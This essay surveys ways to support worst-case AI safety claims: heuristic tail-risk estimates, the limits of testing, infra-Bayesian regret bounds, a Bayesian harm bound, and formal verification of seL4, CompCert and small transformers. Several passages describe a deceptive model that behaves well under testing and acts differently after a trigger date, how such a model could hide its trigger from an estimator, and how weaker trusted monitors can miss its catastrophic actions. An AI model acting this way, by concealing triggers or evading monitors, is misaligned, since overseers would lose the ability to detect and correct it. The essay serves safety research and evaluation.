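# Probability estimates without proofs as support for worst-case AI safety claims

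## What a worst-case safety claim says, and three ways to support it

A worst-case safety claim about an AI system is that it does not fail catastrophically on any input in a stated set. Developers usually have evidence for a weaker claim, that failures are rare on average. A language model that gives a disastrous answer once in a hundred million prompts has a very low average failure rate, but the worst-case claim about it is false.

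Researchers disagree about what could support such a claim. Some want theorems, either limits from learning theory on how much an agent can lose or machine-checked proofs that a program meets its specification. Others doubt that anyone will ever prove much about a large neural network. They would rather estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the network's internals, without proving that the estimate is correct. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, is the main advocate of this approach.

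The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a September 2024 essay, illustrates the problem with a toy example. M is a powerful AI engineering assistant that receives a project description x and suggests an action, M(x). Its users want engineering help, but they never want M to suggest anything that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The essay uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. The term excludes serious harms like a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

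To get a question with a numerical answer, the essay adds a catastrophe detector C, a procedure that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other, and an input distribution D, which gives the probability with which each project description arrives. The quantity to estimate is

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes from D.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this task low-probability estimation. It becomes hard when p is so small that random sampling finds no failures.

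The essay assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that some useful M never sets it off. It also assumes that running C on every output in use would cost too much, since otherwise the operators could block whatever C flags. Nobody knows how to build such a detector. The default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system, which gets more time than M, may question M about its proposals, and flags whatever it does not understand. If M can find catastrophic actions that the weaker system has no chance of recognising, p can be tiny while M is dangerous. A formal C can also be simple. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest defining "M writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. Either way, p is only the probability that C raises the alarm, so a safety claim also needs a separate argument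 that C flags the right things.

### What each kind of support delivers

For an agent that learns by acting, regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy in a reference class. A regret bound is a theorem that limits this loss in every environment of a stated class. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves such bounds for agents whose hypotheses are deliberately vague. Each hypothesis assigns to each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and the outcome may come from any distribution in the set, even one chosen by an adversary. The agent's benchmark is the reward it could secure if the distribution were always the worst in the set. In the two settings the paper covers in detail, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. The result is an inequality that holds if the real environment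 fits at least one hypothesis in the class. Vague hypotheses make this condition easier to meet because they don't require an exact description of the physical world, which no agent can hold. The inequality limits total loss over a long run, so its implications for a single catastrophe depend on how the reward function scores one.

Formal verification produces a proof, which a computer checks step by step, that a program or network meets a written specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, the result has no exceptions, even in untested cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a programme for building AI systems with quantitative guarantees, using a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification about harm needs the world model because whether an output hurts anyone depends partly on those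 surroundings. The world model may be wrong, and the paper gives a simple way to account for this. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, confidence in a policy proved safe over n steps should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and 10,000 steps, that is 99%.

The same programme accepts some results weaker than a proof of perfect safety, and so does *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which describes systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Automated red-teaming, in which a tool repeatedly generates inputs meant to make the system fail, is at level 4. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning a figure that the true probability cannot exceed. An unproved estimate does not meet this requirement,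 even if it is accurate.

A heuristic estimate gives a probability without a proof. In the toy example, suppose that C flags an action only if some internal representation of it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose also that, for each direction, an analyst finds a feature inside M that drives it and is active on one input in 100. If the 20 features are unrelated, the chance that all are active together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This calculation relies on the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason for a relation, as number theorists have long done with the primes. The analyst doesn't need to find a catastrophic input to make the estimate, but its accuracy depends on how well they have searched for relations between the features. If a single hidden cause activates all 20 together, the correct probability is one in 100.

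The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues for heuristic estimates because proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that play no role in the behaviour at issue, and each allowance loosens the final bound. Proving that there is no hidden structure is even harder. A heuristic estimate assumes there is none and can be corrected if some is found. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the subject compares the two as programs. A proof verifier receives a statement with a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid, while a heuristic estimator receives a mathematical expression with some arguments about it and returns its best guess of the value.

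### Why testing runs out

The obvious first step is to test M many times. Suppose we run M on n inputs drawn at random from D, and C flags no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher p would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

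The rule is practical for common failures but not for very rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at this standard. Ruling out a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ takes 3 × 10¹⁵ clean trials. That is three million times as many as the billion model runs that Hilton (2025) gives as an example of a testing budget in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the problem.

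Even very rare failures matter in large deployments. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that heavy use can turn improbable events into eventual certainties. At one failure per million queries, ten billion queries would produce about 10,000 failures. To hold the total risk over Q queries to 1%, the failure rate must stay below 0.01/Q. By the rule of three, certifying that rate takes 300Q trials without a failure, which is 300 times as many queries as the system will handle in deployment.

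Testers can do better than drawing inputs at random. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe model and once in ten against a safe one. A single failed attempt by that campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean random prompts are evidence that the harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. This comparison requires knowing the campaign's success rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how risk grows with the scale of deployment by extrapolating from the test queries that came closest to eliciting a bad output, assuming that past queries represent future ones. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, instead bound the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Their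 guarantee holds whenever the tester decides to stop. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10%, which is useful to know before a release but very far from 10⁻¹⁵.

All of these methods need a known relation between the tests and the world, which a deceptive model undermines. Such a model behaves well during testing because it intends to behave badly later. Hilton's example is a model that infers the current year from its input, acts normally if the year is before 2032, and acts completely differently from then on. Testers could change the dates on a batch of newspaper articles, but a capable model may detect that the rest of the news does not fit. They can instead randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, until the resulting distribution includes an article that would convince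 the model. They may never draw that article, but a good enough estimator would still estimate a probability of catastrophe above zero.

The Alignment Research Center adds that even a rough estimate could be useful for this purpose. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model is very unlikely to take one by accident, whereas a deceptive model takes one whenever it misjudges its situation. The two failure rates may both be tiny and still differ by many orders of magnitude. This argument assumes that the deceptive model has done nothing to defeat the estimator, for instance by hiding its trigger behind a computation that looks random even when the model's internals are examined.

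### From an estimate to a worst-case claim

An estimate of p describes an average over D, but a worst-case claim is about every input. One way to get from the average to the claim is to choose a D that covers every input in the stated set. If each of these inputs has probability at least m under D, then a single input that made M fail would make p at least m. So if p is below m, no failing input exists. This coverage argument establishes the whole worst-case claim, and a suitable D is easy to find because the uniform distribution gives every input the same positive probability.

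The drawback is that m is extremely small. Language models read text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, close to the 48,262 in the small models that Wu and Hilton studied, there are 50,000²⁰ possible 20-token prompts, or about 10⁹⁴, so m is about 10⁻⁹⁴. The estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ from the 20 features is far larger than m and would allow about 10⁵⁴ failing prompts. Twenty tokens is only about one sentence, and at 200 tokens m falls to about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰.

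The coverage argument works only if the true p is below m, and an estimate below m does not guarantee this. The Alignment Research Center's essay gives the example of a family of functions on N inputs, where half never fail, half fail on exactly one input, and no feasible computation tells the two halves apart. Under the uniform distribution, m is 1/N and the true p is either 0 or 1/N. A sensible estimate is the average, 1/(2N), which is below m even though half the functions have a failing input. If the estimates are right on average, the chance that some input fails is at most the estimate divided by m, so 99% confidence that none of the 20-token prompts fails would require an estimate of 10⁻⁹⁶ or less.

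The other way, the ratio argument, limits the risk of failure in actual use rather than ruling failure out. It assumes that no input is more than K times as likely in use as under D. The failure rate in use is the sum of the probabilities, in use, of all failing inputs. Each of these is at most K times the same input's probability under D, so the sum is at most K times p. If p is estimated at 10⁻¹⁵ and K is 1,000, the bound on the failure rate in use is 10⁻¹² per query. Over 10¹⁰ queries, the chance of at least one failure is then at most 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹², or 1%. The queries need not be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

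Learning theorists use the same condition. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) calls a distribution σ-smooth if no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely under it as under the uniform distribution, so K is 1/σ. Most such work assumes that the learner knows the base distribution, which Liu and Roy (2026) call a strong assumption in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*. Li and colleagues also need a known, bounded ratio when their test inputs differ from those in use, and they mention that a tester can secure one by mixing the distribution expected in use into the test distribution. If one test input in 1,000 comes from real use, K cannot exceed 1,000, whatever the other 999 are. But this works only if the tester can already sample from future use.

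K = 1,000 is a bold assumption when users are hostile. If one 20-token jailbreak circulates online and makes up a millionth of all queries, then K relative to the uniform distribution is at least 10⁸⁸. Modelling D on ordinary traffic keeps K small for ordinary users but gives no protection against prompts that have probability zero under D. The Alignment Research Center concedes that, in the worst case, a deceptive model may contain information about a particular input that it will eventually receive and that testers can neither foresee nor construct. The group hopes to use this kind of information in the estimate, but it has no method for that yet.

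A company or regulator might use an estimate as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The ratio argument comes close to this use. Kaur describes the central question of a safety case as whether several different kinds of evidence together justify deploying a system. The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ would be one piece of that evidence. Separate evidence would have to show that C recognises real catastrophes, that K stays below 1,000 and that the number of queries stays below 10¹⁰.

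Both arguments are mathematically sound, but they apply to the true probability p, which the estimate only approximates. If the estimate is 10⁻¹⁵ and the true p is 10⁻¹³, the bound on total risk rises from 1% to 100%, which rules nothing out. A billion trials without a failure would not expose the error, since that result is almost certain under either value. Confidence in the estimate has to come from other evidence, most plausibly the accuracy of such estimates on problems where the true answer was later found.

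## A regret bound for an agent in an uncertain world

A regret bound is a theorem, so anyone who accepts its assumptions has to accept its conclusion. The difficulty is finding assumptions about the world that are true. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is an attempt to make them weak enough to be true by using the vague hypotheses introduced above, each of which allows a set of environments. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the theory is meant to deal with non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses.

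### The game and its benchmark

Learning theorists call the simplest setting a bandit, after the slot machine. In each round the agent chooses one of several options, known as arms, and sees the outcome. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is steady, so the program can learn it. The split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films showing and the light settings, and nobody can predict it. A hypothesis therefore specifies the expected total but not the split.

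Suppose 1,000 drivers set out each day and the program has two settings. The first makes beach drivers wait 10 seconds at red lights and cinema drivers 30, while the second makes everyone wait 18. In the worst case, all 1,000 go to the cinema, and they wait a total of 30,000 seconds under the first setting. Under the second, the total is 18,000 however the drivers split. A planner who knew the number of drivers but not the split would choose the second setting, so the benchmark is 18,000 seconds a day. If everyone happens to go to the beach, the total would have been only 10,000 seconds under the first setting, but regret doesn't include that difference.

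Kosoy and Pathak (2026) state the game in general form in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, and before play begins an adversary picks the true hypothesis, h\*, from that class. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks any probability distribution from the set h\*(x), and chance draws an outcome y from that distribution. The learner sees y and collects a reward r(x, y), where r is a function it knows in advance. The adversary may pick a different distribution each round in response to everything that has happened so far.

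Write v(x) for the expected reward of arm x when the adversary picks the worst distribution that h\* allows, and V\* for the largest v(x) over all arms. The regret is

R = T·V\* − (expected total reward over T rounds).

In Kosoy and Pathak's theorem, the arms are the points of one ball and the outcomes are the points of another, possibly in many dimensions. The reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a system of linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal a constant", that relates the average outcome to the arm. The adversary may use any distribution whose average satisfies the equations. For every arm, the equations must have a solution among the outcomes, and the plane formed by their solutions must not be tangent to the ball of outcomes. A number S between 0 and 1 measures how far the plane is from being tangent.

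### The theorem and the idea of its proof

The theorem is that one learner has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for every T and every true hypothesis in the class. The constant grows polynomially with the dimensions, 1/S and the range of the rewards. The learner also runs in polynomial time. No learner can improve on the order √T, because the class includes the stochastic linear bandit, for which theorists had already proved that limit. Kosoy had obtained a √T bound for a broader class in 2024, and Appel and Kosoy improved its dependence on the dimension of the class from quadratic to linear. Neither paper showed that its learner runs in a reasonable time.

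The learner in the proof keeps a set of pairs, each made up of an arm and an average outcome, that it has reason to think possible. The set is an ellipsoid that starts tiny and only grows. The learner rates each arm by the worst outcome the ellipsoid contains for it, and plays the arm with the best rating. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the learner plays that arm first. The ellipsoid leaves out bad outcomes that the adversary has yet to produce, so any wrong rating is too high.

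This optimism limits how often the learner can lose a lot. Say the learner plays its chosen arm n times and averages the outcomes. If the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the reward was nearly as good as the rating, and the rating was at least about V\*, so the learner has lost almost nothing. If the average falls outside, the learner may have lost a lot, but it enlarges the ellipsoid to include the new average. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, and the volume is bounded above, so this can happen only about log n times.

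An average of n noisy outcomes is off by roughly 1/√n, so the uneventful blocks add about T/√n to the regret in total. The surprising blocks add at most n each. Setting n to T^(2/3) balances the two and gives regret of about T^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds before constants and logarithms. To reduce this to √T, or 1,000, the learner has to check the running average after every round and move on as soon as the evidence against its ellipsoid is strong enough, rather than wait for the block to finish. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved it to √T from their notes.

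Appel and Kosoy use a more general argument, which extends one from *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). In each round the agent acts so that it either loses little or learns something that helps distinguish the remaining hypotheses. Its predictions come from a simulated betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis. If the market's predictions kept differing from those of a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would profit steadily and end up with more than all the money in the market, which is impossible. For N hypotheses, the total prediction error therefore stays below ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the game lasts. With a million hypotheses and δ at 1%, that limit is about 19. Adding hypotheses requires little extra data, although it may require much more computation.

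### Why the worst environment in a set is a useful one to plan for

Ordinary regret bounds don't apply when the true environment is missing from the hypothesis class, and the agent can then behave absurdly. In an example from David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an agent has two actions, one of which always has a higher loss. All its hypotheses are bandits, in which the probability of each observation depends only on the action just taken. The agent takes the worse action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently when the pattern first breaks. If the observations are coin tosses, the pattern continues for 20 rounds about once in a million times. The policy therefore has very low regret under every hypothesis the agent holds, but if the observations really do alternate forever, the agent always takes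 the worse action.

Enlarging the class can't fully solve this problem, because the world contains the agent itself and other agents just as complicated. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players who each try to learn the other's strategy. A strategy that does well against everything in a class may lie outside that class, so at least one of the players may face an opponent it has no hypothesis for.

A hypothesis that describes only part of the world avoids the problem. Matolcsi compares it to knowing that a hot stove burns, which is enough to keep a hand off the stove and needs no model of the weather. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles. People's behaviour fits only a set of distributions, and may depend on what the robot did earlier. The robot's guarantee still holds as long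 as people's behaviour stays within that set.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, in which case the agent's average reward comes close to, or exceeds, the highest worst-case value among them. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the content of the true hypotheses. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but its guarantee is worthless because its worst case is the lowest possible reward.

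An alternative is to make no assumption about the world and compare the agent with the best of a list of policies, as learning theorists do in agnostic learning. But according to Kosoy and Pathak, the regret in such bandit problems grows with the square root of the number of policies, and for infinite lists there are impossibility results. Measuring regret against a worst case sets a lower standard, which is a large part of why the infra-Bayesian theorems can be proved.

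### One disaster inside the bound

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in Appel and Kosoy's paper, a regret bound of 2√T allows a total loss of 2,000 units over a million rounds, which is 0.2% of the most the agent could earn. The bound doesn't limit when the losses occur, so the agent could earn nothing for 1,000 rounds in a row while the benchmark earns 1 in each. That disaster would use half of the allowed loss.

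The theorem doesn't cover a disaster that loses 1,000 units in a single round, because it assumes that no round loses more than 1. To cover it, we have to rescale the rewards so that the disaster loses 1 unit and an ordinary round loses at most 0.001. The bound is still 2,000, which now allows 2,000 disasters. All the ordinary rounds together could lose only 1,000 units on the new scale, so the bound no longer limits ordinary losses. A better proof cannot fix this for the class that Kosoy and Pathak study, because any regret bound that covers the whole class has to grow like √T. Over a long enough run, such a bound allows at least one disaster.

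Regret is a poor measure of catastrophic risk for two further reasons. It is an expected value, so an allowance of 2,000 units also permits a 0.2% chance of losing everything in every round. It also measures only the gap between the agent and the benchmark, so if the best arm carries a 1% risk of a fatal accident in its worst case, an agent with zero regret may carry that risk too.

### Traps, and asking for help

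In these bandit games, the agent's past actions never change which arms are available or their worst cases, so V\* is always attainable. The real world, however, has traps, which are actions whose damage nobody can undo.

Matolcsi's example of a trap has two possible environments. In the first, opening with action A sends the agent to Heaven, where it gets the full reward of 1 unit per round for ever, and opening with B sends it to Hell, where it gets nothing. In the second, the outcomes are swapped. If the agent opens with A with probability q, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the second, so it is at least T/2 in one of them. Later learning doesn't help, because the agent finds out which environment it is in only by taking its first action, which it can't undo.

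*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) draws the general conclusion that traps make it impossible to guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, even for a finite class of environments. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing the agent's life into episodes and resetting the world after each. The paper points out that, in practice, this means assuming either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Neither assumption holds for the engineering assistant M if the failure at issue is a doomsday device. The bound that Appel and Kosoy prove for reinforcement learning, where actions do change the state of the world, is episodic, so it relies on the second assumption.

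*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut and colleagues, similarly objects that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Most online learning algorithms in effect try everything and see what works. The paper counts any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, a much broader use of the word than the Alignment Research Center's. It holds that AI systems in high-stakes uses need a designated supervisor they can ask for help.

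In the Heaven and Hell example, if a human who knows which environment the agent is in answers one question before the first move, regret falls from at least T/2 to the regret from asking the question. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to get a regret bound that holds in the presence of traps, by letting the agent hand some of its decisions to an adviser. The result covers a finite number of Markov decision processes (environments in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action), each with finitely many states.

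The guarantee now depends on the adviser. A human who also cannot tell Heaven from Hell can only guess on the agent's behalf. If M proposes a design whose consequences no supervisor can follow, asking for advice achieves little. The plan to have a less capable, trusted system judge M's output had the same weakness. The agent also has to recognise when to ask. This is manageable with a finite list of possible environments, because the agent can check whether the next action is a trap in any of them, but the check misses traps that occur only in environments not on the list.

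### A theorem that bounds the probability of harm

Regret adds up losses over many rounds, but a safety claim has to cover the next action. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) proposed deriving quantitative guarantees from Bayesian posteriors, the weights a reasoner gives to rival theories after seeing the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and colleagues, proves a bound of this type.

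The reasoner starts with a collection of theories and gives each a prior weight. Every theory assigns a probability to the data and to the event that a given action causes harm. One theory in the collection is true, in the sense that it generates the data. Pick a small number δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ the largest value, over all theories, of (posterior weight × probability of harm under that theory) ÷ (δ × prior weight of the true theory).

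The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory seldom push its posterior weight far below its prior weight. One divided by that posterior weight behaves like the fortune of a gambler in a game with no advantage to the player, and such a gambler has at most a chance δ of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1/δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior weight. When this holds, the right-hand side of the inequality, evaluated at the true theory, is at least the true probability of harm. Taking the largest value over all theories can only raise it.

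The bound applies to a single action and requires neither an adversary nor a long run. Its tightness depends on δ and the true theory's prior weight. If that weight is one in a million and δ is 1%, the divisor is 10⁻⁸. If a theory with a posterior weight of 10⁻⁹ then predicts certain harm from an action, the bound on that action is 10%. At a posterior weight of 10⁻⁸, the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. Certifying a risk of one in a million requires every theory that predicts certain harm to have a weight of 10⁻¹⁴ or less. Even then, the guarantee may fail 1% of the time. Lowering δ to one in a million would reduce that failure rate to match, but it would also make the divisor 10,000 times smaller and the bound looser by the same factor.

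More data will shrink the weight of any theory that predicts the data badly. But some theories agree with the true one about everything observed so far and differ only about the next action. The ratio of such a theory's weight to the true theory's weight never changes. If such a theory predicts harm, the bound stays high, and an operator who blocks every action with a high bound will block this one whether or not it is dangerous. This is a cautious way to treat a possible trap, but the system may end up doing very little.

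The assumptions are demanding. The true theory must be in the collection with a positive prior weight, which is the realizability condition that infra-Bayesianism is designed to avoid. The operator doesn't know which theory is true, so they must assume a minimum for that weight. A simplicity prior that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of description would give a 1,000-bit theory a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Someone must also define harm precisely enough for every theory to give it a probability. The posterior weights and the maximum must then be computed, or approximated with proven limits on the error.

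### Do the guarantees favour this approach?

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview, Kosoy argues for insisting on theorems. A proof that an AI design is aligned would leave doubt only about whether the model's assumptions hold. Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on "a sequence of heuristic steps, each of which might be erroneous", with unstated assumptions. Kosoy also argues that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know how their results carry over to new systems and larger scales.

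This is a fair criticism of the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ for M, where a single overlooked common cause would raise the probability to one in 100. But some rival theories of alignment also aim at guarantees, including Bengio's programme and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Infra-Bayesianism is distinctive because its theorems still apply when no hypothesis describes the world exactly. The claim that the world satisfies at least one of the agent's hypotheses is also an unproven judgement.

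Matolcsi, who studied the theory on a research fellowship, concluded that the general guarantees so far provable about infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", though the theory may bring the problem closer to a solution. One reason is that the policy with the alternating pattern still has low regret when the hypotheses are infra-Bayesian bandits. If the observation 1 is unpleasant for the agent, an adversary that can make 0 and 1 alternate could do more damage by producing 1 every time. The alternating sequence is therefore never the worst case, so a theorem about worst cases doesn't rule out the agent behaving foolishly when that sequence occurs.

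The underlying problem is that the agent can waste good luck without incurring regret. Suppose that the best true hypothesis guarantees 0.5 per round, but an agent that acts sensibly would in fact get 0.8. An agent that wastes 0.3 in every round still gets the guaranteed 0.5, so it has no regret. Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that knows hot stoves burn and expects the worst of everything else. The rain stops and it finds a coin. None of its hypotheses accounts for this much good luck, so it celebrates by touching the stove.

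Richer hypotheses can remove some of these flaws. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observation is 1 in rounds whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and 0 in the rest. No simple law describes the whole sequence, but "the observation is 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9" describes much of it. Under that law an adversary could produce 1 in at most two thirds of rounds, and the square-free sequence has 1 in about 61% of them. An adversary would give up the other 6% of rounds if the sequence also tricked the agent into a damaging action every time. The sequence is therefore close enough to the worst case that being fooled by it would give the agent high regret. Nobody knows how many laws an agent would need for the real world, or how detailed they would have to be.

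Kosoy replied to such doubts that reasonably good regret bounds already existed for some natural classes of hypotheses, and that an algorithm with a good bound for much richer classes very likely exists. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that most of the work lies ahead, but reports no obstacle that casts doubt on the whole project. The papers of 2024 to 2026 have since confirmed part of this, with √T bounds and, in one case, a fast algorithm, but they don't answer Matolcsi's main objection. Matolcsi had already noted that the exact size of the regret bound makes no difference to these examples, and an agent with slack can waste it no matter how quickly it learns.

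### The theorem's learner and a trained network

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* contrasts two ways of working. The more common way is to start from an algorithm that might lead to advanced AI and look for a way to make it safe. Kosoy instead starts from precise safety criteria and looks for algorithms that provably meet them. The resulting regret bound applies to the algorithm in the proof, such as the one that maintains an ellipsoid and plays the arm with the best rating. A large language model is whatever weights its training produced. Nobody has shown that any such model follows an algorithm of this kind, or that its regret is low in every environment of a stated class.

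Observed performance cannot supply the missing step, because a model that behaves well until 2032 and then turns on its users has a record with no failures until then. The theorem rules this out for its own learner because it applies to every environment in the class, including those in which conditions change in 2032, whereas a performance record covers only the environment that produced it.

At present, developers could run the theorem's learner instead of a network only for very simple problems. Kosoy and Pathak show that small changes to their setting make the learner's task NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, is enough to make finding the best arm hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis. They also construct a case in which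 finding the best arm is easy when the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

Learning can also require too much data. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an environment that gives reward only after the agent types a secret password. The environment has no traps and a short description, but guessing a 40-bit password takes about 550 billion attempts on average. A regret bound that covers such environments has to allow for those failed attempts.

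Kosoy accepts that the finished system would still need checking after a proof about its design, and compares this to a provably secure protocol whose user picks a birthday as the password. Someone would have to check that the program implements the algorithm, that the reward function measures what people care about and that the world satisfies one of the hypotheses. A network produced by ordinary training has no algorithm to compare it with, so a proof would have to start from the network's weights, as formal verification does.

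## A formally verified program and a formally verified small network

Engineers have mostly applied formal verification to programs that people wrote, and the history of those programs shows which faults can remain after a proof. One of the best known is the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and stops other programs from interfering with one another. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code implements an abstract specification of its behaviour. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

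Later proofs showed that seL4 also protects the integrity of programs' data and controls the flow of information between programs, according to *The seL4 verification project*, a summary by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. On two processor families, the executable code provably matches the C source, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. But the group warns in *The Proof* that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

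seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. About 340 lines of assembly code (in the ARM version) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, the kernel must manage the processor's caches correctly, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, and real hardware has others, such as the timing of operations.

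One of these assumptions turned out to be false. The July 2026 release notes from seL4 (2026) describe a bug in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough privileges could unmap a page of memory and then request cache maintenance on it. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped, and the resulting fault crashed the whole system. All previous versions had the bug, even in verified configurations, because the proof assumed that cache maintenance was correct. The same release fixed a worse bug in an unverified configuration, which let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The developers found several of the other bugs fixed in the release while extending the proofs to new configurations.

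### Bugs in a verified compiler

CompCert, a compiler that translates C into assembly code, has a theorem that if compilation succeeds and the C program has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code behaves as the source requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point.

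Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which prepares the source for the verified stages. One made the test "−1 is at most 1" evaluate to false. Two more failures arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number. The assembler rejected the resulting code, so it did no harm. After the developers fixed the front end and verified more of it, about six CPU-years of testing produced no wrong code, a result Yang and colleagues could not report for any other compiler.

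Bugs have continued to appear outside the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe a fault in an unverified routine for copying memory, which led to wrong code on four processor architectures. They also found errors in the specification, which for several processors did not list all the registers that certain instructions overwrite. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in those registers, but if a developer had added a standard optimisation that used one of them, the compiler would have produced wrong code even though every proof still passed.

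These cases are good evidence that proof works within its scope. Six CPU-years of random testing is a serious attempt to break a compiler, and the verified stages withstood it. The known faults were in unproved code or in the description of the hardware. However, both projects started with a program whose developers could explain each part and with fairly clear ideas of correct behaviour, neither of which is available for a trained network.

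### Proving how often a network finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved theorems about trained networks. The networks' task, called max-of-K, was to read K numbers and output the largest. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. The networks were very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and on average they answered 99.92% of inputs correctly.

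Each theorem gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy when every input is equally likely. If C flags wrong answers, this is equivalent to an upper bound on p, the probability of failure. The first part of the proof shows that a certain computation, run on the weights of any network with this architecture, never returns a number above the true accuracy. The second part is a record of that computation on the actual weights. This record takes up nearly all of the proof, so the team measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations.

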